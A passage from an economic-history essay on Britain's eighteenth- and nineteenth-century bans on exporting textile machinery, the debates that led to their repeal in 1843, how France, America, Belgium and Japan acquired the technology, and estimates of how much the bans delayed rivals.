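The obvious alternative was to list which machines could be exported. In 1826 Littleton proposed that a select committee draw up schedules of allowed and prohibited machines, and the customs act of 1833 included a schedule of prohibited articles. But inventors produced new machines faster than Parliament updated the schedule. By 1843, according to Gladstone, the ban covered old and clumsy articles but missed new and valuable ones. Dalhousie added that Treasury orders already permitted the export of most things on the schedule.

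Licences also gave smugglers cover. An exporter would get permission for a large quantity of machinery and ship it in instalments, keeping a running account of what remained. Since the machines travelled in pieces, officers could hardly tell whether a crate held the kind of machine the licence described. Some applicants thought the Board's permission so hard to get, or so much a matter of favour, that they appointed a "trusty friend" to manage their case. Gladstone knew of no real misconduct, but he thought it wrong in principle for Parliament to restrict a trade and then let ministers decide whom the restriction would bind.

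A refusal did not always stop an exporter. Philips described one applicant whose machine, the Board told him, was clearly prohibited. The man replied that he would have preferred a licence for the sake of his reputation, but that his customer was waiting and the machine would leave the country within twenty-four hours with or without one.

Honest firms suffered more from the uncertainty. In 1843 a member told the Commons that a foreign customer had offered a machine-maker an order worth £100,000 the previous autumn. The machine-maker could not accept until he knew whether he would get a licence, and the customer, who was in a hurry, placed the order abroad.

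Over time the Board became more permissive. The official value of legal machinery exports rose from about £60,000 in 1831 to £387,000 in 1840, and most of the increase went to Europe. In 1842 the government began licensing cotton and woollen machinery more widely, and manufacturers in those trades did not object. It left out flax and linen machinery because flax spinners objected. Jeremy, who studied the Board's minutes and registers of applications, concludes that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the great ingenuity of the officials who ran it.

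### The tools that made the machines

The worst contradiction was that the law still prohibited the export of many textile machines but required no licence to export the machine tools used to build them, apart from a few tools on the schedule of 1833.

Tennent gave the fullest account of this in February 1841. He warned members not to picture files and hammers when they heard the word "tools". Some of the planing machines were twenty or thirty feet long, and some lathes could finish in a few hours an iron beam that a man would have needed weeks to polish by hand. These tools gave a machine its precision and did work that had depended on a craftsman's long training. He said Britain was telling foreign machine-makers that they could have the tree (the tools) but not the fruit (the machines made with them).

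Tennent's best example was Dyer's card-making machine. Workers had once made the wire-toothed cards used in carding by hand, bending each piece of wire and pushing it through a hole pierced in a strip of leather. Dyer's machine took in a coil of wire and a strip of leather. It cut the wire into equal lengths, bent each piece twice at a right angle, pierced the leather, pushed the two points through and bent them again on the far side. It did this three hundred times a minute, and one boy could look after two or three machines. Tennent had been told that the law classed it as a "tool" for making cards, and the only obstacle he could see to exporting it was whether its screw was thick enough.

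This was a large trade. A machine-maker whom Philips trusted estimated that the tools Britain had exported in each of the previous few years would have equipped eight or ten of the country's largest machine-making works. A foreign firm with such tools needed only one spinning frame to copy, rather than a smuggled frame for every customer. Tennent had seen a possible source at the Gewerbe Institut, a technical school in Berlin. His hosts there showed him rooms holding models or originals of every complex machine that England used to spin silk, wool, flax or cotton, and assured him that they received each improvement as soon as it appeared.

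Supporters of repeal took the opposite lesson from the exemption. The Spectator claimed that neither Europe nor America had a single works making machine tools, which Britain had always let them buy, while foreign capital was going heavily into the textile machines that Britain withheld. On this view, free export had held back foreign competition and the ban had created it. The claim was too strong, because Tennent had found continental workshops starting to make their own tools, though he agreed that theirs cost more and were not as good. Cheap British tools may well have delayed foreign tool-making while speeding up foreign machine-making, which would have worked against the government's aim of keeping spinning machines from its rivals.

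### The makers against the users

Huskisson had tolerated these inconsistencies because British machine-makers wanted to sell abroad, while most of the textile manufacturers who bought their machines wanted to stop them. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, argued for the makers in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). He said the ban sacrificed the people who made machinery for the "imagined benefit" of those who used it.

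The ban clearly lost the makers business in 1826, a bad year. That May, Hume presented petitions from Manchester's machine-makers and their workmen. According to Hansard's summary, the firms had foreign orders worth £20,000 that they could not lawfully fill, while their own men were going hungry for lack of work. Foreign agents were in Manchester hiring those men, which had been legal for two years, and said they would stop if they could buy the machines instead.

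The textile manufacturers believed that they had far more to lose. Hindley pointed out that a cotton mill with £60,000 worth of machinery also generated about £60,000 a year in wages and profits. A machine-maker who equipped such a mill abroad would earn the price of the machinery once, while a foreign town would gain the wages and profits every year. William Felkin of Nottingham made the same case to the committee of 1841, putting the yearly wages and profits of the English hosiery trade at £1,177,000 and of lace at over £1,645,000. The Spectator replied that Felkin's own figures undermined his case. He had valued the average stocking frame at £4 and dated many of those in use to the reign of William and Mary, about the time of the first export ban. A trade worth over a million pounds a year could hardly depend on keeping such a machine from foreigners.

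Babbage also answered the fear that foreigners would buy one set of machines and then stop buying. He wrote that new models replaced old ones so quickly that a foreign mill would have to keep buying or be undersold by British mills. He added that repeal would help British mills too, since they could sell their old machines abroad when they bought new ones. The committee of 1825 had been similarly confident, arguing in a passage Babbage reprinted that foreign manufacturers lacked the enterprise and capital to compete seriously with Britain's main industries.

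When Hume tried to bring in a repeal bill in May 1826, Littleton objected that the committee had heard only one side, since nobody from Lancashire, Glasgow or Birmingham had given evidence (Hansard). He granted that foreigners would copy English machines in time, but said the copies so far were imperfect and needed English workmen to repair them. Hume had complained the year before that the committee had learned little when it invited the manufacturers to send witnesses and say which machines worried them. Hume withdrew the bill for lack of support. Trade was depressed, and Huskisson, who favoured repeal in principle, was unwilling to alarm the manufacturers further.

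Littleton's point about imperfect copies was the most persuasive argument made for the ban in the 1820s. It held even if the ban sometimes failed, as long as foreigners stayed some way behind. The same argument came up that December, when one member said that anybody could copy English machines from the drawings in encyclopaedias. Another replied that inventors had made many improvements since the encyclopaedia in question appeared in 1821. If those were secrets, he asked, why should the country not profit from them for as long as it could? Robert Torrens, an economist who generally favoured free trade, likewise thought that a nation should keep whatever exclusive advantages it had.

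By 1841 the manufacturers no longer agreed about the ban. Thomas Ashton, a leading cotton manufacturer, told the new committee that he did not fear foreign competition so long as Britain kept its artisans. James Marshall, who spun flax in Leeds, thought it more important to drive foreign machine shops out of business than to preserve a slight superiority in machinery. The Glasgow Chamber of Commerce supported repeal. The Manchester chamber declined to oppose it, although its vice-president testified against repeal.

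Another hostile witness, a Mr Westhead, admitted that commercial bodies had sent no one to speak against repeal because they did not want to look inconsistent. They were campaigning against the Corn Laws, the duties that kept out foreign grain and made bread expensive, and could not easily oppose free trade in machines at the same time. The Spectator mocked them for this in June 1841. Westhead's explanation weakens ministers' later argument that manufacturers must have lost faith in the ban because they had stopped defending it. Some had lost faith, but others kept quiet to avoid undermining the campaign against the Corn Laws.

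The committee recommended complete repeal, and people later said the vote had been six to five. Gladstone told the Commons that this was misleading. The five had voted for an amendment that also recommended changing the law immediately, but left the extent of the change to the government and Parliament. On the same day, 3 June, John Heathcoat moved that the committee could not recommend immediate and unconditional repeal. His motion lost by eight votes to one. Heathcoat was a lace manufacturer who already had a factory in France with English machinery, workmen and yarn, so he had no reason to object if the ban raised his French competitors' costs.

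### Repeal, and the register that nobody tried

Gladstone introduced his bill in August 1843, and much of his speech was about enforcement. Machinery was widely smuggled, as were brandy and tobacco. He did not excuse the smuggling, but he pointed out that the state put up with it for brandy and tobacco because the duties on them raised immense revenue, while the machinery ban raised none. The ban also gave foreign governments a retort whenever Britain asked them to lower their tariffs, it sent orders to Belgium, and by then, he argued, it put foreign manufacturers at only a small disadvantage.

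Opponents of the bill first complained that it came at the end of the session, when many of the members who cared most had left town. The Commons passed the second reading by 96 votes to 18. According to Hansard, members agreed the next day by 40 to 15 to consider the bill in detail, and Hindley, who had led the opposition, voted with the majority. Ministers then added the measure to a general customs bill, which passed the Lords on 21 August. Lord Stanhope remarked that too few peers were present to make up a jury.

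Stanhope noticed that ministers were making two claims that were hard to reconcile. They said the ban stopped nothing, so repeal would hardly increase exports, but they also said repeal would win Britain a great new trade. A group of machine-makers had told Gladstone that relaxing the law would bring Lancashire orders worth at least £300,000, and that otherwise they would get no more than a tenth of that, mostly for models. If the makers were right, the ban was preventing a large volume of exports.

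Both claims could be true if one was about British sales and the other about foreign purchases. A determined foreign buyer could smuggle out an English machine or order a copy from a works in Belgium or France. The English maker could not advertise for the smuggled sale, and lost the sale altogether when the buyer ordered a copy. The ban affected British firms' sales far more than foreign mills' ability to buy machines.

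The opponents' one practical proposal was to make machine-makers report on their machines. Hindley told the Commons that the government was trying to stop machines in the wrong place. He said it should require every maker to submit a regular list of the machines he made, because when a firm built something for export, its workmen and the whole district knew. Stanhope suggested a similar scheme in the Lords, under which makers would tell officers who had bought each machine. Westhead had been willing in 1841 to adopt what he called "surveillance". Nobody answered the idea in any detail, and Parliament never tried it.

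The proposal for a register of machines deserved more consideration. A port officer saw a crate of unfamiliar parts for a few minutes, whereas a register would have recorded each complete machine and its buyer. Large firms in the main towns of Lancashire and Yorkshire built much of the machinery. An official could have visited the buyer's mill to check that the machine was there.

The scheme also had gaps. Lace manufacturers built their own machines, and a mill owner could resell a machine after its maker had registered it. The witnesses who opposed repeal in 1841 admitted that an effective ban would have to cover machine tools, hardware and even iron and steel. Two of them, Herdman of Belfast and Holland Hoole, were unwilling to go that far, though Westhead was willing. Tennent thought that Britain could no longer withdraw the freedom to export tools without infuriating the Continent. Belgian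 firms were by then building and exporting their own machines, which a register in Manchester could not have covered.

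## How did other countries learn to build and run the machines?

The Belgian machine works that British manufacturers feared in the 1840s originated with one emigrant mechanic, and successful cotton spinning in Rhode Island originated with another. In both places, local merchants had money and customers before the mechanic arrived. The Rhode Island merchants also had spinning machines, but nobody who could make saleable yarn with them. A smuggler could deliver a machine for about 25 per cent extra, but the buyer still had to set it up, keep it running and train people to use it, which often took years.

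### France hires an exile

The French state began recruiting British craftsmen early. Its chief recruiter, John Holker, was a Catholic from near Manchester who had joined the Jacobite rebellion of 1745, the last serious attempt to restore the exiled Stuarts to the British throne. Imprisoned on a charge of treason, he escaped to France and joined the army there. In 1751 he returned secretly to England to recruit craftsmen and collect tools and cloth samples. According to LARCA's *The Holker Album*, an account of his book of textile samples, the French state then gave him money to make cotton textiles at Rouen with English technology.

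The Rouen works was making machinery by 1753, two years after the mission, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry. The great spinning inventions did not yet exist, and Holker mainly brought over methods of finishing cloth, such as bleaching, dyeing and calendering (pressing cloth between rollers to smooth it). These methods crossed the Channel with a group of workers and their tools. In the mid-1750s the French government made him an inspector general of manufactures and asked him to find other industries that could use English methods and workers. He later got a spinning jenny out of England, and in 1769 he started France's first factory for vitriol (sulphuric acid). The king ennobled him in 1775, according to *Holker, John (1719-1786)* in the Franklin Papers.

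Many skilled emigrants struggled in their new countries. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, an extract from a book by the historian Barrie Trinder, explains that they often could not repeat a familiar process because the raw materials were different and the right tools and building methods were missing. Industrial spies often lacked the language and technical knowledge to understand what they saw. Holker seems to have recognised the emigrants' problem, since he also wanted the French to learn to make the steel, files, furnaces and good firebricks that an English mechanic in Rouen would have missed.

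France still depended on British workers a generation later. Arthur Young, an English writer on farming who toured the country between 1787 and 1789, visited a cotton mill at Louviers that he thought the most considerable in France. Four Englishmen from Arkwright's mills ran it. He also wrote that the French knew nothing of casting cannon solid and then boring them until an English manufacturer named Wilkinson arrived. *Skills and the Diffusion of Innovations from Britain in the Eighteenth Century* (Mathias 1975) quotes both remarks. Young was patriotic, but he had no obvious reason to invent the four managers.

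### American machines that did not work

Americans had less help from the state and fewer immigrants to choose from. They had several disappointments in the 1780s, including the spinning mule that Joseph Hague could not assemble in Philadelphia.

The Pennsylvania manufacturing society that Tench Coxe addressed in 1787 tried to acquire both workers and designs. It sent James Walsh, a factory superintendent, to England with a £50 letter of credit to hire workmen. Coxe also sent Andrew Mitchell to make models of factory equipment. Garmon relates that the British authorities discovered Mitchell, who fled to France without his plans. By 1788 the society had built three jennies and a carding machine. It was always short of yarn because it could weave cloth faster than it could spin thread, and a fire destroyed the factory in 1790.

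*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) points out that any reasonably competent carpenter could build a jenny, so the society's success with them is not surprising. Arkwright's water frame was much harder to copy. Its pairs of rollers had to be slightly further apart than the length of the cotton fibres. If they were too close, they broke the fibres, and if they were too far apart, the yarn came out lumpy. The rollers, spindles and gears also had to be made accurately, which required a skilled metalworker until machine tools could make them to a standard.

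John Wyatt invented a roller spinning machine in England in 1738, three decades before Arkwright's patent, and his partner Lewis Paul patented it. The machine used the right principle but failed. *Cotton and Its Manufacture*, a nineteenth-century American history, suggests that it could not spin good yarn because it lacked essential details, such as grooves on the rollers.

Moses Brown, a retired merchant in Providence, Rhode Island, learned the same thing at his own expense. In 1789 he went into cotton with his future son-in-law, William Almy, and bought hand-powered machines from other manufacturers. That April he leased an empty shed by the falls at Pawtucket so that he could run machines by water. He bought more machines and had others made. Some of this machinery followed Arkwright's design, according to the New England Historical Society. The Rhode Island Historical Society's *Almy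 & Brown Records* says that none of the machines worked well enough for commercial use, and that Brown decided to give up and return to retirement. But he kept control of the firm's finances and continued to look for a skilled workman.

### What Slater knew

He found Samuel Slater, who had started work in a Derbyshire cotton mill at ten and served his apprenticeship under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Arkwright. Slater decided to emigrate after reading that Pennsylvania had offered a £100 bounty for building a carding machine. In September 1789, aged 21, he sailed from London as a "farm labourer", and posted a letter telling his mother only hours before he boarded, according to American Heritage. The only document he took was his indenture, which he hid, according to an earlier article in the magazine.

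Slater landed in New York on 18 November and went to work for a manufacturing company there, but thought its machinery "not worth using". On 2 December he wrote to Brown. Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System* quotes the reply that the firm was "destitute of a person acquainted with water-frame spinning". Brown offered him all the profits if he could make the machines work. Garmon says this meant the first six months' profits, while American Heritage says it meant whatever remained after interest and depreciation. Slater promised to take nothing if his yarn was not as good as England's.

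Slater reached Pawtucket in January 1790. Historians disagree about whether he altered Moses Brown's machines or built new ones, but within two months he had water-powered spinning machines running on Arkwright's principle, with help from two skilled local men, Sylvanus Brown and Oziel Wilkinson. The carding machine took until December. By Housman's account, the mill made its first yarn on 20 December. The firm sold its first lot of entirely machine-spun yarn in June 1791, nineteen months after Slater landed.

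Brown already had a version of the machine when he hired Slater, but it spun bad yarn, and he needed someone who had spent enough years beside a working frame to see why. This is tacit knowledge, and Brown could probably have bought it only by hiring a person who had it. Popular accounts emphasize Slater's memory instead. Housman, for example, has him crossing the Atlantic with Arkwright's plans "tucked safely in his head". Slater did need to remember the machines, especially if he built new ones, but he also needed local craftsmen who could make the parts he described.

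The skill then spread from person to person. Garmon cites an estimate that only fifteen spinning mills were working in the United States by 1808, and that Slater, his partners or his former employees owned half of them. If the estimate is right, most Americans who wanted to spin cotton by machine still needed someone from Slater's circle or another experienced immigrant.

Recruiting skilled immigrants did not guarantee success. In 1791 Coxe and Alexander Hamilton promoted a much grander venture, the Society for Establishing Useful Manufactures in New Jersey, which was to run a national textile factory. They recruited British mechanics for it. *Receipt from William Pearce, 18 November 1791* records a $50 payment from Hamilton for cotton machines, and Pearce had signed for the same amount in September. The society abandoned its factory in 1796. Garmon blames mismanagement and a failure to adapt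 British factory methods to a country of farmers. Slater, by contrast, hired whole families to work in his mill and kept the local custom of giving work out to households.

A New York mill used imported models more successfully because it also had workers who understood them. When Henry Wansey, a Wiltshire cloth manufacturer, visited in May 1794, he found twelve or fourteen workmen from Manchester and twenty-six looms. They had built all the machinery on site from models brought from England and Scotland. It included improved versions of Arkwright's machines, and looms with a type of shuttle that Wansey had only recently introduced in his own mill. He thought the cloth very inferior to English cloth and said the firm was attempting too many things. As a competitor, he may have judged the mill harshly, but he had no motive to exaggerate how modern its machinery was.

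### The machine-maker of Verviers

William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, had already worked in Russia and Sweden when he reached Verviers, in what is now Belgium, in 1799. The merchants of this old wool town knew how to buy wool and sell cloth, but they had no machines for carding and spinning. Cockerill contracted with one of the leading firms, Simonis and Biolley, to build them, and the machines were running within about two years. As at Pawtucket, a man who could build the machines brought the technology across the border, but people in Verviers had less to learn because they already knew the rest of the trade.

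Cockerill sold machinery, unlike Slater, who spun yarn. In 1807 Cockerill opened a machine works at Liège, which supplied carding and spinning machines to manufacturers in many parts of Napoleon's empire. His son John later added ironworks and engine-building at nearby Seraing. The Cockerills were a single family, but their emigration was a much greater loss to Britain than a spinner's. An emigrant spinner could run one mill, while a machine-maker could equip a whole region and train the mechanics who would become his competitors.

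### Lowell's loom

Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant rather than an artisan, toured British textile mills shortly before the War of 1812. *Appleton, Nathan*, the Dictionary of Unitarian and Universalist Biography's entry on one of Lowell's investors, describes the two men meeting in Edinburgh, where Lowell was studying the industry, intending to start it in America. By 1813 he had a prototype power loom, a corporate charter and a mill site at Waltham, Massachusetts.

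According to the National Park Service, Lowell had seen successful looms, while earlier American attempts had been inadequate. A power loom has to reproduce, with levers, cams, gears and springs, movements that a weaver coordinates by hand and eye. Cartwright's first version, of 1785, took two strong men to work. Even after he improved it, the weaver had to stop every few minutes to coat the warp threads with paste so that they did not fray. A machine of 1803 did this in advance, and *Cotton and Its Manufacture* credits it with making the power loom practical. By the time Lowell visited, British manufacturers had solved some of the worst problems, and he could see which solutions worked.

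*The Age of Invention* reports that Lowell came home without drawings or a model. According to his partner Appleton, Lowell had already built a model that seemed to work when he invited Appleton to invest. Other accounts give more of the credit to Paul Moody, the master mechanic Lowell hired to help him build a machine from memory. Looms were running at Waltham by the autumn of 1814. According to *Invention & Technology*, their cloth was worse than Britain's but so cheap that it kept selling even after British goods flooded the American market in 1815.

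British law was hardly designed to stop this transfer, since Lowell was a foreign merchant who looked at looms and went home. It worked because Massachusetts by then had a mechanic of Moody's ability. If Lowell had brought the same memories to Philadelphia in 1783, he might have done no better than Hague. America's absorptive capacity, its ability to put foreign technology to productive use, had grown by Lowell's time, partly because of immigrants like Slater.

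A loom of the Scottish type arrived in Rhode Island in 1817. *Cotton and Its Manufacture* identifies it, rather than Lowell's Waltham loom, as the model for most later American looms.

### Bounties, patents and societies

Receiving countries had practised this kind of recruitment for centuries. From the fourteenth century, European rulers issued import patents, which gave a monopoly to whoever brought a new trade into the country, whether or not he had invented it. England used them extensively to attract foreign craftsmen. Even in the eighteenth century, technology travelled in both directions. According to ERIH, the Ravenhead works in Lancashire cast glass by a method that came from France.

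American promoters used most of the same methods. Coxe wanted his Pennsylvania society to send a committee aboard every arriving passenger ship to look for people who could build useful machines. The society lobbied the state legislature for bounties. Coxe also agreed to pay the passage of George Parkinson, a British mechanic, in return for models of Arkwright's machinery. After Parkinson arrived, Hamilton's Treasury helped with his living expenses, and Thomas Jefferson's State Department granted him a patent in March 1791.

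Jefferson was uneasy about recruiting artisans because he preferred to leave workshops in Europe and worried that open recruitment would provoke a diplomatic dispute. He compromised by arranging passage for artisans' families but not for the artisans themselves. Hamilton had fewer doubts. He believed every independent nation had the right to pursue its own interest in its own way unless a treaty forbade it. Thomas Digges, an American in London, offered to print a thousand copies in Dublin of Hamilton's 1791 report on manufactures and distribute them around England and Ireland. He also wanted Hamilton to advertise a bounty for emigrating artisans in British newspapers.

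Some of this publicity was so effective that Benjamin Franklin felt obliged to publish a pamphlet in England in 1784 denying that America would give newcomers free land, livestock and slaves. Once Pennsylvania had a few machines and mechanics, it copied Britain's laws. It banned the export of textile machinery, punished artisans who left with a £350 fine and twelve months in prison, and fined anyone who enticed them £100.

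Garmon concludes that public ventures failed and private enterprise succeeded, which is true of the factories. But Slater crossed the Atlantic because Pennsylvania's legislature had offered a bounty, though he never built his machines there. The legislature did not have to identify good artisans or smuggle them out of England, because the bounty attracted people like Slater who judged for themselves that they could do the work. Few governments had a recruiter like Holker, who knew whom to hire because he had worked in Manchester.

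### Britain's mechanics

Kelly and colleagues have tested how much mechanical skill mattered within England. They argue that an inventor like Arkwright could turn his idea into a machine only because England already had many clockmakers, toolmakers and founders. Insurers at the time divided the contents of a cotton mill into "millwright's work", meaning the power supply, and "clockmaker's work", meaning the machinery. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken so many of London's best clock and instrument makers that he could scarcely find any for ordinary jobs.

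The study compares industrialisation across the 41 counties of England, measured by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. It estimates earlier skill from the 1851 census by counting how many men aged 60 or over born in each county were mechanics or toolmakers. Most of them would have begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s, under masters who had themselves trained a generation earlier. This measure of skill, together with wages in the 1760s and access to markets, explains 70 per cent of the variation in textile employment between counties. A county with 1 per cent more skilled men had about 2 per cent more of its men in textiles. Wages had a stronger effect in the other direction, and a county where they were 1 per cent higher had about 6 per cent fewer men in textiles. Literacy, local banks and nearby coal did not help predict where the textile industry grew.

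Mills may have attracted mechanics instead of the other way round, so Kelly and colleagues predicted skill from the fee for apprenticing a boy to a watchmaker in the mid-eighteenth century, before Arkwright's machines made cotton mills common. Fees should have been lower where such craftsmen were plentiful, and the later textile boom could not have affected them. Using these predictions hardly changed the results. They also checked trades whose technology was not changing, such as shoemaking and food processing, and found that skill and low wages explained little there.

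Forty-one counties is a small sample, and a low watchmaker's fee might reflect other things about a county. The study also compares places within England, so it does not measure how much a shortage of mechanics held back France or America. But its findings fit what happened there. Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool-holder in France around 1750, some forty years before similar lathes appeared in England and America, and nobody in France developed it further. Highly skilled workers also earned considerably more in France than in England, which helps explain why they kept crossing the Channel despite the law.

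### From artisans to machine tools

*Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* summarises Jeremy's finding that individual artisans were at first the main carriers of the technology Britain was trying to protect, followed by small teams of specialised workers and finally by machine tools.

The examples above fit this sequence fairly well. In 1790 Slater knew enough about both carding and spinning to equip a small mill almost alone. The New York mill of 1794, which did both spinning and weaving, had a dozen or more men from Manchester. As mills added more kinds of machine, each machine took longer to master, and one emigrant was less likely to know them all.

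Machine tools then replaced some of the skill needed to make parts. Manchester became the world centre for developing these tools in the 1820s, because textile machines by then contained many cast-iron parts that needed accurate shaping. Textile machines were also becoming easier to operate. In 1825 Richard Roberts of Manchester patented a self-acting mule, which automatically moved the carriage and wound the yarn, work that a spinner had needed years to learn.

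According to the summary of Jeremy's account, British policy never adapted to the growing importance of blueprints and hardware. The emigration acts suited the period when one man could take an industry abroad with him, but Parliament kept them until 1824 and afterwards left most machine tools free to export.

The shift was gradual, and people remained important throughout. Many factories in Britain and America still used hand-operated mules in the 1860s. Even in 1841, Thomas Ashton was confident about foreign competition only if Britain kept its artisans, who had been free to leave for seventeen years.

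### Books and foreign teachers in Japan

By the time Japan began to industrialise, Britain had long since repealed its bans, and anyone could buy British machines and manuals. Yet most countries outside Europe and North America did not develop modern industry. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) argues that one reason was language.

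A search of library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages found that in 1870 English, French, German and Italian accounted for 84 per cent of them. Someone who read only Arabic could have found 71. Japan was then no better off than other poor countries, and its language lacked words for much of the new technology. Its first modern cotton mill, at Kagoshima, began with an English book that a local lord showed to his adviser. The adviser knew Dutch but not English, so he had the book translated into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired him.

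The Japanese government produced English-Japanese dictionaries in 1862 and 1871 that gave translators a common technical vocabulary, and then paid for translations. Government employees made up 74 per cent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. Japan had translated 8 Western technical books by 1860 and 608 by 1900. Manufactured goods rose from about a fifth of its exports in 1883 to around 60 per cent by 1896.

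Many other things changed in Japan in those years, so Juhász and colleagues looked for a pattern across industries. If books mattered, the industries that had the most to learn from British technology should have grown fastest. They used 460 English technical manuals to measure how closely each industry's vocabulary matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textiles scored high and charcoal-making scored low. They compared the scores with export growth between 1880 and 1910 in 37 countries and regions.

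In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster, and productivity 1.2 points faster, in industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure. The effect appeared only from about 1890, once Japan had built up its technical literature. Countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages showed a similar but smaller effect. Other regions showed no such effect on average, and in the poorer ones the industries closest to British technology tended to do worse.

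This is good evidence that codified knowledge mattered, though Juhász and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient. Their measure deliberately excludes tacit knowledge, on which Japan was also spending heavily. One official who bought equipment abroad said the country needed to bring back "a live machine" (a foreign instructor) as well as "a dead machine". The government hired 2,400 foreigners as teachers and advisers, who supplied 9,506 person-years of training. In 1876 they cost about 2 per cent of government spending.

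Japan's hiring of foreigners had peaked by 1875, but its exports did not take off until almost a decade later. That suggests instructors alone were not enough, although their students would also have needed time to reach the factories. Japan's new engineering college, led by a young Scottish engineer, taught in English from British manuals. In the 1890s, cotton mills with at least one college-trained engineer were more productive than those without one. These engineers had learned from both the manuals and the foreign instructors.

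## How much did the bans delay rivals, and what did they cost Britain?

All the main British textile machines reached foreign mills while the bans were in force. It is harder to say how late they arrived, and much harder to say how much of the delay the bans caused. A French mill owner in 1790 also faced a revolution, a shortage of mechanics and competition from cheap British yarn, any of which could have held him back. Clark (2002), in *The Spread of the Industrial Revolution, 1860-2000*, a chapter for economic history students, admits that nobody knows how much the laws slowed the export of British technology.

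### When the machines arrived

Clark gives the earliest use he could find of each invention in each country. This table shows those dates as years behind Britain, with the date of first British use in brackets.

| Country | Spinning jenny (1768) | Water frame (1769) | Mule (1779) | Power loom (1800) | Watt steam engine (1775) | Steam railway (1825) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 10 | 21 | – | 3 | 7 |
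| Germany | 14 | 14 | 20 | 42 | 16 | 10 |
| United States | 7 | 20 | 10 | 11 | 28 | 5 |
| Belgium | – | 32 | 42 | – | 16 | 10 |
| Netherlands | – | 16 | 60 | – | – | – |
| India | – | – | 38 | – | 25 | 28 |

The dates are rough. Parman (2018), in *The Great Divergence*, a set of lecture slides, puts Germany's first Watt engine eight years after Britain's, half Clark's figure. Their dates for cotton spinning are closer. Parman has the first cotton mill reaching France 7 years after Britain, Germany after 13 and the United States after 20, but Austria after 30, India after 46 and Brazil after 75. Britain's laws treated France and Brazil alike, so they cannot explain why the lag was ten times as long in Brazil. Brazil's first mill dates from about 1846, three years after Parliament repealed the last of these laws. Machines were easier to smuggle into France than into Brazil, but France also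 had far more people who could use them.

Steam engines and railways give some idea of how fast foreigners took up inventions that Britain did less to keep. *The West Yorkshire Textile Engineering Industry, 1780-1850* (Cookson, 1994) reports that Matthew Murray of Leeds was selling steam engines in northern Europe by about 1800. By the time railways spread, engine-builders could emigrate freely. Yet the United States took longer to start using Watt's engine than any of the spinning machines, so a technology could evidently spread slowly even without much of a ban.

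Railways spread abroad faster than the water frame, which took three years longer to reach France, four years longer to reach Germany, 15 longer to reach the United States and 22 longer to reach Belgium. These differences probably exaggerate the effect of the ban, because by the 1830s all four countries had machine shops and experienced mechanics that they had lacked in the 1770s. But railways also needed far more capital, which should have slowed their spread.

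The date of a country's first machine is also a poor guide to how many followed. France had its first jenny within four years, but Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, cites estimates that in 1790 France had only 900 jennies and Britain had 18,000. In the mid-eighteenth century, each country had spun about 3 million pounds of cotton a year. The ban on exporting machinery can hardly explain the gap in jennies, because the original jenny cost only about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and French carpenters could have made 18,000 if French spinners had wanted them.

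### Wages, coal and war

One explanation for France's lag is that Britain had high wages and cheap coal, so replacing workers with machines became profitable there sooner. Critics reply that British workers may have earned more because they produced more, in which case their labour was not expensive for what it produced. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda also found more textile work in English counties where wages were low, although a comparison within England cannot show why France lagged.

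Machines were more expensive abroad, partly because skilled mechanics earned more there. A mill owner who could hire spinners cheaply but had to pay high wages to anyone who could build a spinning frame had good reason to delay mechanizing.

Tennent told the Commons in February 1841 that coal cost twice as much on the Continent as in England. Expensive coal raised the cost of making iron machinery, but it mattered less to the early spinning mills, few of which used steam. Even in the 1840s, the typical French cotton-spinning firm had no steam-powered machines, and Juhász found no sign that spinning had grown faster near coalfields during the Napoleonic Wars.

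The wars of 1793 to 1815 are the hardest factor to allow for, because they both hindered and helped Britain's rivals. France's 21-year wait for the mule included the Revolution and seven years of war with Britain, when it was harder to recruit British workers and bring in machines. Later, the fighting made raw cotton scarce and expensive. But war also kept out British yarn, which mattered a great deal.

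### What the blockade did for French spinning

In late 1806 Napoleon tried to close the Continent to British goods. Juhász used this blockade to test the infant-industry argument, which holds that a new industry may become competitive if its firms are protected from foreign rivals while they learn.

The blockade suited the purpose because it worked unevenly. French troops guarded the Empire's coast well enough, but British merchants found other routes. In the north they smuggled goods, with difficulty, through the island of Heligoland and the Swedish port of Gothenburg. In the south they used Gibraltar and Malta, and after 1808 they could send goods overland through Spain, which had risen against French rule.

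Juhász used ship movements reported in the newspaper Lloyd's List to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) before and during the wars. She counted a kilometre by sea as 0.15 of a kilometre by land because shipping was much cheaper. On this scale, the average department's distance from London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. The proportional increase was greatest in the north-west, which had been closest to England, and smallest in the south-east. British yarn had to travel much further than before to reach Lille, but only a little further to reach the south.

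She then compared these changes with the number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. The Empire's total number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. The largest increases came along the Channel, while some southern departments lost spindles as their modern firms went bankrupt. An increase in shelter from the 25th to the 75th percentile of departments added about as much spinning capacity per head as the average department had in 1812.

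Juhász found the same result after allowing for literacy, nearby cities, universities, fast streams and coal, which could also have caused this growth in the north. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new technology to adopt, did not shift in the same way. Napoleon did not favour cotton either. He disliked its dependence on imported fibre, and in 1810 he offered a million francs to anyone who could invent a machine for spinning flax.

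The effect lasted well beyond the wars. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. In the published version of the study, Juhász (2018) reports that industry in these regions also produced more per head until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. The long-run estimates are less certain than the wartime ones because the statistical link between distance and spindles was fairly weak in the smaller set of departments that France kept after 1815.

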